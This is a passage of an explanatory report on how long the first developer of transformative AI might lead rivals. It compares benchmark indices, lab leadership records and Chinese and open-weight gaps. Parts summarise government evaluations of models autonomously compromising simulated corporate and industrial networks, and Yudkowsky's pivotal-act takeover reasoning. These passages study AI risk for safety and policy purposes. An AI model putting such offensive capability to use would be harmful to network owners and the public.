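# How long a lead the first developer of transformative AI would have

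## What a lead window is and why its length matters

When one AI company reaches a new capability, the others follow, sometimes within weeks and sometimes after a year or more. The length of this delay matters because many plans for handling very powerful AI assume that the first developer will have some time to act before anyone else can build the same thing.

Results on a simulated break-in to a company's computer network give a small example of a lead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulation as a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise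 networks end-to-end*. (The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than a real attack.) Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, though by then a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing in 6 of 10. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June for anyone to download, did not finish. It got about as far as an Anthropic model from November 2025, according to AISI's July paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

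The *lead window* is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a given rival reaching it. If the first developer reaches capability *c* at time *t*₁(*c*), and rival *r* reaches it at time *t*ᵣ(*c*), then

W(*c*, *r*) = *t*ᵣ(*c*) − *t*₁(*c*).

The window depends on both the capability and the rival, so a statement such as "Anthropic is four months ahead" is incomplete without both. For the simulated break-in, Anthropic's window over OpenAI lasted weeks, while its window over people who rely on downloadable models was still open in July.

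The choice of capability can change the measured lead a good deal, even against the same rival. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compares models on an index that combines many tests. On that index, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind the best publicly available American models when its weights came out. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the same model's hacking ability in July 2026 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A difference in scores does not convert directly into months, but the 95-day figure alone would have suggested a closer result.

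This report is mainly about the lead window for *transformative AI*, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most research work itself. No existing system meets that standard, so nobody can observe that window. People have to estimate it from how quickly rivals have caught up with the *frontier*, the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date.

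### Three kinds of rival

The nearest rival is usually another leading closed laboratory. "Closed" means that the company keeps its model's parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) on its own machines and sells access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way. They have comparable amounts of *compute*, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and they hire from the same pool of researchers. They are also subject to the same governments, so a law or an agreement could in principle bind all of them at once.

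A Chinese laboratory has less compute because American law restricts the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but an American law that slowed American companies would not slow it. Estimates of how far Chinese laboratories are behind the frontier vary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at three to six months, possibly widening to nine.

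The third rival is anyone who can download an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters are public. When such a model catches up, the leader loses its lead over a very large number of people on the same day. They need no research staff and only enough compute to run the finished model, which can be cheap. AISI put the price of one long attempt at the simulated break-in at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses those options if the weights become public. Anyone with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

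The Chinese window and the open-weight window are different, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so for some time the company had a capability that downloaders lacked. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its weights, that interval would last indefinitely. Some open-weight models are also American. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

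A rival may also choose not to match a capability when it could. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the data it used to train K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test, the released model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the precaution scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified those figures, but if they are right, the model lost only a modest part of its ability. Still, an estimate of a lead should specify whether it runs until a rival could have the capability or until the rival does have it.

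### Why the length matters

Suppose the first developer of transformative AI does not trust itself to control a system with open-ended goals, so it builds one that does a single bounded task and then stops. The task might be finding and repairing flaws in the software that runs power grids, or carrying out a fixed programme of research into making later systems safe. This is plausibly much less dangerous than letting a powerful system run without limits, because the system has less time and scope in which to go wrong.

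But stopping the system does not prevent others from building their own. After some months a rival reaches the same capability, and it may put no limits on its system. Unless the task changed what later developers can do, the limited system has only gained time, and its value depends on how much. If the window is nine months and the task takes four, five months are left to use the results.

The lead window lasts until the first rival that would build a system without limits can do so, and that may not be the nearest rival. If the leading closed laboratories all agree to the same limits, the window lasts until the Chinese laboratories catch up. If those laboratories agree too, it lasts until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, after which no agreement among companies covers everyone who can run it. Each further agreement can therefore lengthen the window, by an amount that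 depends on how far behind the next rival is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. His *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He argues that because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's compute, become able to build AGI. He expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would only delay the point at which weaker actors could build AGI. Preventing it would take a complete halt to both hardware and software progress everywhere.

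He then considers a developer that builds something too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source group might do it a year later. He concludes that the first developer must use its system for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an uncontrolled AGI. His example is destroying every advanced chip in the world, which he says he does not recommend and uses only to indicate the level of power required. Any system capable of that is dangerous, so the developer must choose between a safe system that changes nothing and one that could change enough but has to work correctly on the first attempt.

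The intervals in the post run from six months to three years. Yudkowsky does not derive them, and they are more illustrations than forecasts. His conclusion would still hold if the true interval were somewhat different, because it depends on two other premises. The first is that a single late actor with an uncontrolled system can do irreparable damage, whatever systems everyone else has by then. The second is that no ordinary means, such as law, treaties or control over the supply of chips, will stop every such actor in the meantime. Someone who doubts either premise can accept that rivals catch up quickly and still reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky also thinks a long window would not be enough, because having to succeed on the first critical try would be a terrible problem even with unlimited time.

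His 2022 ordering of rivals, which put the open-source group behind the big corporate laboratory, has held up only in part. In 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka places 71 days behind the best closed models of the time. In that case, people who downloaded the model reached that level at the same time as the corporate rival.

Others think the length matters because a longer lead leaves more room for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether the leader handles the most dangerous period safely. A developer with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, for instance by delaying for six months to get better assurance that its systems are safe, but the same delay would put a developer with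 a two-month lead four months behind a rival that kept going. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies this to *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of frontier development to gain time for safety work. He says that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, in a passage quoted at the start of *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She suspects that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which gives a government no point at which it could begin to slow down.

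### The view that being first matters little

On an opposing view, AI spreads gradually and no single first developer matters much. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives the economic version, in which rivals can also invest, imitate and move resources, so an early lead wears away. On this view, one company would never have transformative AI while the rest of the world had nothing like it. Many systems would be of similar strength, and the organisations that used them well would gain more than the one that built them first. A careless actor who got such a system late would face defenders who had had equal or better ones for some time.

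Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, but within weeks OpenAI had a model that could finish the same simulated attack, so a model can be far ahead of the trend without being far ahead of its closest competitor. AISI treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to repair their systems first. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security executive Alex Stamos put that time at "something like six months" after Mythos Preview appeared.

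Yudkowsky also expects rivals to catch up, but he disagrees with the gradualists about what a latecomer can do once it has. If defence keeps pace, a short window is tolerable and may even be welcome, because it stops any one developer from gaining too much power. But a short window is a disaster if one uncontrolled system can defeat every defence. Experience with software flaws somewhat favours the gradualists, since defenders can patch a flaw before attackers get the tool that finds it. It is much less clear that defenders could prepare in a similar way for a new biological weapon or a system that improves itself.

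There is also disagreement about whether leads shrink at all. RAND's report simulates competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions and finds two stable patterns. In one, the gap closes because technology spreads and investing quickly is difficult. In the other, feedback that favors the leader passes a threshold, and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. That feedback can come from a widely used product generating data for its own improvement, or from profits paying for infrastructure that rivals cannot afford, so it does not require AI that improves itself. The simulations identify the conditions for each pattern but do not settle which holds in the real economy, and economic dominance differs from a lead in model capability. Still, they give a reason not to assume that followers will keep catching up as they have in recent years.

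### The steps of an estimate

A reader can estimate the length of the lead window, or check someone else's estimate, by working through the following steps.

1. Define the window. Name the capability and the rival, and decide which events start and stop the clock: the end of training, first use inside the company, public release, or publication of the weights.

2. Measure past gaps between that kind of rival and the frontier. Raschka's method is to take the day on which an open-weight model came out and look back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

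3. Correct the measurements. A benchmark score can overstate or understate what a model does in practice, and, as Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached a given score earlier with a model it kept private.

4. Explain the gaps. Followers catch up by acquiring compute, by training on the outputs of stronger models (*distillation*), by learning or stealing other people's methods, and by hiring. Export controls work against some of these. A gap that comes mainly from a shortage of chips will behave differently in future from one that comes mainly from a secret.

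5. Project the gap forward to transformative AI. A single fitted line is not enough. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on that date. When the day came, Raschka measured 93 days on a related index. Dborin had already given a reason for doubt: when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average gap was almost flat, at just under five months.

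6. Judge what the time is good for. A few weeks might be enough to warn a government or patch critical software, while a research programme might need years. The answer also depends on how much of the window the leader would spend on slowing down, and on whether the lead is large enough to amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one that would let its holder dominate the world.

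## Deciding what to measure

A figure such as "six months behind" depends on the capability and the rival, but also on which dates it compares and whether it measures the gap in time or in score. These choices matter a lot, as people who looked at Kimi K3 in the same month came to very different conclusions. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that, until Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot claimed less than that headline in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, writing that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models.

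### One skill or a general index

Kimi K3 ranked first on a test of front-end code (the part of a website that users see) in which people vote for the result they prefer. The Decoder reported that the model solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved nearly 90%.

A developer can also choose which skills to report. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous Substack writer scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step tasks with tools, and none tested hacking, biology or serious mathematics.

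Someone worried about attacks on computer networks should measure hacking skill and ignore web design. But transformative AI would need many skills at once, so people who estimate the lead usually start from an index that combines many benchmarks, which can be done in more than one way.

The simplest measure is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs every model on the same tests under the same conditions. Version 5.0.1 of its index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The company chooses the weights, which don't account for difficulty. If two tests each count for 10%, a model that goes from 10% to 20% on the harder one gains as much as a model that goes from 80% to 90% on the easier one. The tests also change, so scores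 from different versions are not strictly comparable. An update in August 2026 raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

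expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart two models near 145, but it is soon of little use further away, where every model scores close to 0% or 100%.

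Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to match the formula to the recorded scores as closely as possible. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. Epoch then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a difference of 10 points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

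This removes the hand-picked weights, and models need not have taken the same tests to be compared. But, as Epoch AI notes, a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field. Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, and old scores can shift when new results are added to the fit. Neither index corrects for developers training their models towards the benchmarks.

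### Which rival and which date

The leader and the follower can each be a company or a country. A country's frontier is the best model that any of its companies has, so measuring it leaves out the weaker companies. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the Chinese models, although the United States as a whole was ahead.

Each side also has several dates, from the end of training to public release. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched the model on 7 April, 42 days later. A leader can use a model inside the company as soon as it works, for instance to speed up its own research, so the completion date is usually the better start for a lead window. Outsiders mostly have only release dates. The error this causes is the difference between the two sides' delays:

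true gap = measured gap + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If both developers wait two months before releasing a model, the delays cancel out. If the leader waits four months and the follower one, the gap between release dates understates the lead by three months. A later section covers how long companies actually hold models back. Open-weight models have an additional date, when the weights are published. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model.

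### Time or score

A gap in index scores is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points below the best closed one, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can also be roughly converted into task length. The organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. When ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of that length, so 8 points would mean tasks roughly three times as long.

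Converting a gap in points to months requires a rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An 8-point gap is about seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one, so when progress speeds up, a gap can shrink in months while staying the same in points. In July the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than earlier Chinese models had been, but added that "the months are denser now".

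There are two ways to state the gap in months. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach where the frontier stands now. Suppose that the leader's best model scores 60 and the follower's scores 48, and that the leader has been gaining 2 points a month. The leader was at 48 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months whatever the follower does next. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's speed:

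| Follower's future gain | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 points a month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 points a month | 6 months | 4 months |

If the leader's score is *S* points higher than the follower's, the backward-looking gap is *S* divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking gap is *S* divided by the follower's future speed. The two gaps are equal only if the two speeds are equal.

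The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are both lead windows W(*c*, *r*). The backward-looking gap is the window for an old capability that the follower has just matched, and the forward-looking gap is the window for the leader's newest capability, which the follower has not matched yet. The time a developer of transformative AI would stay ahead is a forward-looking gap. Most published figures are backward-looking, because measuring that gap requires no forecast. Using a backward-looking figure for the forward-looking gap assumes that the follower will get from the old capability to the newest one as fast as the leader did.

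### Models that arrive in steps

Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely equals that of any earlier frontier model. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 52 in January and one scoring 57 in April, and the follower releases one scoring 55 in July. Counting from the leader's next-higher score gives a gap of three months, which is probably too short, since the leader may have been able to reach 55 before April. Counting from its next-lower score gives six months, which is probably too long. The true gap probably lies between the two. A third method is to fit a smooth trend line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines. This uses more data and shows whether the gap is growing, but the result depends on the shape of curve chosen. It can also hide a sudden change, so a follower that has jumped ahead of its own trend will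 look further behind than it is.

Raschka measures a follower's lag from the next model above it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does the same. It puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind in June, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier, though Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then. Both writers also measure on the day a follower's model comes out, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. Epoch instead averages over every day in the period, which gives a longer gap for the same models.

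Scores are uncertain, so the analyst also has to decide when a follower counts as having caught up. Epoch AI refits its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. That rule gives an average gap of four months for early 2026. Requiring only that the open model's score be higher gives a gap of six months on the same data.

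### Kimi K3 as a worked example

scaling01 wrote within days of the announcement, before Epoch had published an ECI score for Kimi K3, and had to estimate one. The Artificial Analysis index already had the model at 57. The two indices agree closely, and a curve through models that have both scores turned 57 into an ECI of about 158. Epoch's first test results then came in. Together with results that Moonshot had reported, they allowed a direct calculation of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and scaling01 used this lower figure. It put Kimi K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

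The resulting backward-looking gaps were as follows.

| Method | On ECI | On the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| From the next model above | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| From the next model below | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Between fitted trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

The choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. scaling01 prefers ECI and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, since multi-step tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight at the time. Kimi K3 was strong at both, but the early ECI estimate included FrontierMath, on which it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. This is a reasonable argument for using ECI to measure general capability, though a company choosing a model to buy might well prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

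Epoch AI's own score for Kimi K3 later came out at 157.3, almost 2 points above the estimate. That is still between Epoch's scores for GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the estimated gap remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. This range understates the uncertainty because it treats the score as exact. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score were at the bottom of that interval, the gap would be seven to eight months, and at the top it would be about three to four.

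Both indices also leave out the cost and time a model needs to get its score. On a test of long office projects, Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5, but it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). That is one reason scaling01 thinks even ECI's estimate of the gap is too short.

The forward-looking estimate needed more assumptions. Claude Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index to an ECI of 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The trend lines for single companies reach it earlier, Moonshot's on 23 December 2026 (8.6 months) and Zhipu AI's on 31 December (8.8 months). These dates cannot all be right, because Moonshot is Chinese, so China's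 best model must reach 161 no later than Moonshot's does. The dates differ because the lines are fitted to different sets of models, and the spread roughly indicates how much the estimate depends on the fit.

These gaps also start on 7 April, more than three months before the analysis, so the remaining wait was about five to eight months. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees first had a version of the model, would lengthen the gaps to between 10 and just over 12 months. By 2 August no Chinese model in Epoch's scores had reached 161. Kimi K3 was still the closest, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released that day, scored 156.4.

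## Gaps between the leading closed laboratories

A leader's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory. Every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since March 2023 has belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI published a history of these records in July 2026. A model sets a record by scoring higher than every earlier model, and its lead lasts until the next record-setting model comes out.

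### The record of who led

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it had the top score on Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, followed by o1-mini (96), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) and GPT-5 (61). Seventeen models took the top spot after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and led for a median of about seven weeks. The index does not cover models from before 2023, though Epoch thinks it unlikely that any of them led for longer than GPT-4.

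In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 times that the lead "changed hands", but that includes eight times when one OpenAI model replaced another. Counted by company, OpenAI led for about 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

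Seven weeks is too short for the lead window, because a company that overtakes its own model has not lost its lead to a rival. But 180 days is too long, because OpenAI kept releasing better models while rivals were matching its older ones. The table instead counts from the day a model set a record to the day another company's model reached the same score. It covers records from April 2025 to April 2026 and uses Epoch's September scores.

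| Record model | Came out | First match by another leading closed laboratory | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
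| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

For all 16 records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median window is 90 days, almost twice the median time at the top. The windows vary a lot because labs release new models at intervals. Gemini 3 Pro matched four OpenAI records on the same day, when the oldest was seven months old and the newest was six weeks old.

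### What a change of leader can and cannot show

Some of these windows depend on score differences far too small to mean anything. Two of them grew between Epoch's July and September scores only because the fit of the index changed. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3. The two models are level at 147.10 in the July scores, which would make o3's window 84 days. In the September scores Grok 4 is 0.15 points behind, so the window lasts 216 days, until Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro's window grew from 56 days to 126 because Claude Opus 4.6 matched it in the July scores but fell 0.09 points short in September's.

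The order at the top of Epoch's list has also changed between editions. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in the July edition, and Fable 5 led by 0.8 in September. The 90% intervals around the September scores are about six points wide, so it is not clear that either model was better.

Epoch points out that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A newcomer would then have to be clearly better to take the lead. But a lead window ends when a rival draws level, which may happen well before the rival is clearly better, so allowing for uncertainty in the scores would shorten many of the windows.

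An overall score also cannot show that a rival has matched the leader in a particular skill. Finding out when the rival caught up in that skill requires giving both models the same test.

### A matched capability: the simulated network attack

AISI has done this for hacking with "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated break-in described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model starts with access to a company's network and has to explore it and work through the steps until it controls the whole network. AISI tells the model to attack and allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The test is easier than a real attack because there are no defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts.

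Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also succeeded three times, on 23 April. Going by launch dates, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in this capability was 16 days.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, measured by when each company had its model internally, is unknown. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview 58 days before GPT-5.5 came out, so the lead could have been nearly two months if OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as soon as it worked, or almost nothing if OpenAI held it back for as long as Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

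Ten attempts is also a small sample. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, twice as often as GPT-5.5. But if the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Stronger evidence that Anthropic was still ahead comes from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version finished three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic therefore still led OpenAI on that harder task in May.

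Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both score too close to the maximum on AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks to be separated. Six of the tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

OpenAI also seems to have matched Mythos Preview in general capability in about two weeks, though this comparison involves more guesswork. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.5, has an ECI of 161.7, against scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix software flaws before any public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, sold access to GPT-5.5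 from the day it came out.

### A longer lead from a new method, and the leads of late 2026

Rivals took longer to match the first *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model. Google's first reasoning model in Epoch's data came out in January 2025 and scored half a point less than o1-mini. Anthropic passed o1-mini on 24 February 2025, 165 days after its release, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Chinese company DeepSeek had passed it five weeks earlier. By then OpenAI had also released o1, which no rival matched until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March.

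A long lead is harder to find in the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 still had the top ECI score on 1 September, 84 days after its release, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come within 1.4 points of it after 30 days, and the intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on both of its main indices, which measure general capability and coding.

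A laboratory can tie with a rival in score and still lead in other ways. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1 on the general index, so the same money would pay for about two and a half times as much work. For a laboratory that wants to use its models as researchers, that might be worth more than a few extra points. OpenAI may also have led in particular subjects. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models had scored nearly 90% in July. But a test cannot measure a large lead when scores are already this close to 100%, and a rival that later reached 98% might still be well behind on harder problems.

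### Why these leads are short

The leading laboratories can all afford to train very large models, though their compute is only loosely similar. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, but marks these estimates as speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher with roughly an eighth of the compute. Among laboratories this large, several times more compute evidently does not guarantee a lead.

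The leading laboratories depend on the same suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips they use, including the ones Google designs, so no laboratory has a generation of chips to itself for long. Researchers also move between the companies and take what they know with them.

The laboratories are also working on much the same things. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, Google and Anthropic both had one within six months. Rivals can often respond without training a new model from scratch. In Fast Company's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, says much of the progress now comes after a model ships, from further training or from giving it more time to reason. This makes adapting much faster. Longpre was mainly explaining why open-weight models catch up, but the argument applies at least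 as well to laboratories with more compute.

The shortest windows are probably too short for imitation. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nobody could study a rival's model, work out how it was made and train an equivalent in that time, so OpenAI must have had its own models nearly finished. These windows measure how close two parallel projects were. The windows after GPT-4 and o1-mini, which lasted between five months and a year, are better evidence of how long a rival needs when it has to learn something first.

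If several laboratories reach transformative AI by scaling up methods they all use, the gap between them could be weeks. If one of them reaches it through an idea the others have not taken seriously, a case like o1-mini seems a better guide to its lead.

### Whether the leads might lengthen

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are a few months behind. *AI 2027* argues that a leader's advantage compounds, because the company with the best model uses it to do AI research faster and so gets the next model sooner.

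One critic thought it was very wrong to assume a single front-runner with everyone else three or more months behind. The critic argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to each other and that the race between them was a big part of the story. The critic also expected "slipstream effects" to keep helping followers catch up, as researchers change jobs or talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI had once been the clear leader but no longer was.

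Kokotajlo partly agreed. He said that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, which counted against the scenario's assumption. He still found the assumption a reasonable guess. He thought the race might be so close only because OpenAI had faltered, in which case "regression to the mean" (the tendency of unusual situations to become more ordinary again) would give one company a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

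His argument depends on what the ordinary situation is, and the ECI record offers some support. With a median window of 90 days, a lead of a couple of months is normal. But regression to the mean only gives a reason to expect that some company will have such a lead at a given time, not that the same company will keep and extend it, as OpenBrain would have to. OpenAI's three long periods at the top are the closest real equivalent, and each ended when Google or Anthropic released a better model.

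Whether leads will grow depends mostly on AI research automation, and on whether it helps the leader more than rivals gain from following it. A laboratory could also lengthen its lead by keeping its best model private, because rivals would then have no outputs to learn from and might not know what was possible. The ECI record up to September 2026 shows little sign that leads are growing. OpenAI's four records from December 2025 to April 2026 lasted 126, 112, 96 and 47 days before Anthropic matched them. The falling durations aren't good evidence that leads are shrinking either, because Claude Fable 5 matched the last two records on the same day, so the later one necessarily lasted less time.

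## Gaps to Chinese and open-weight models

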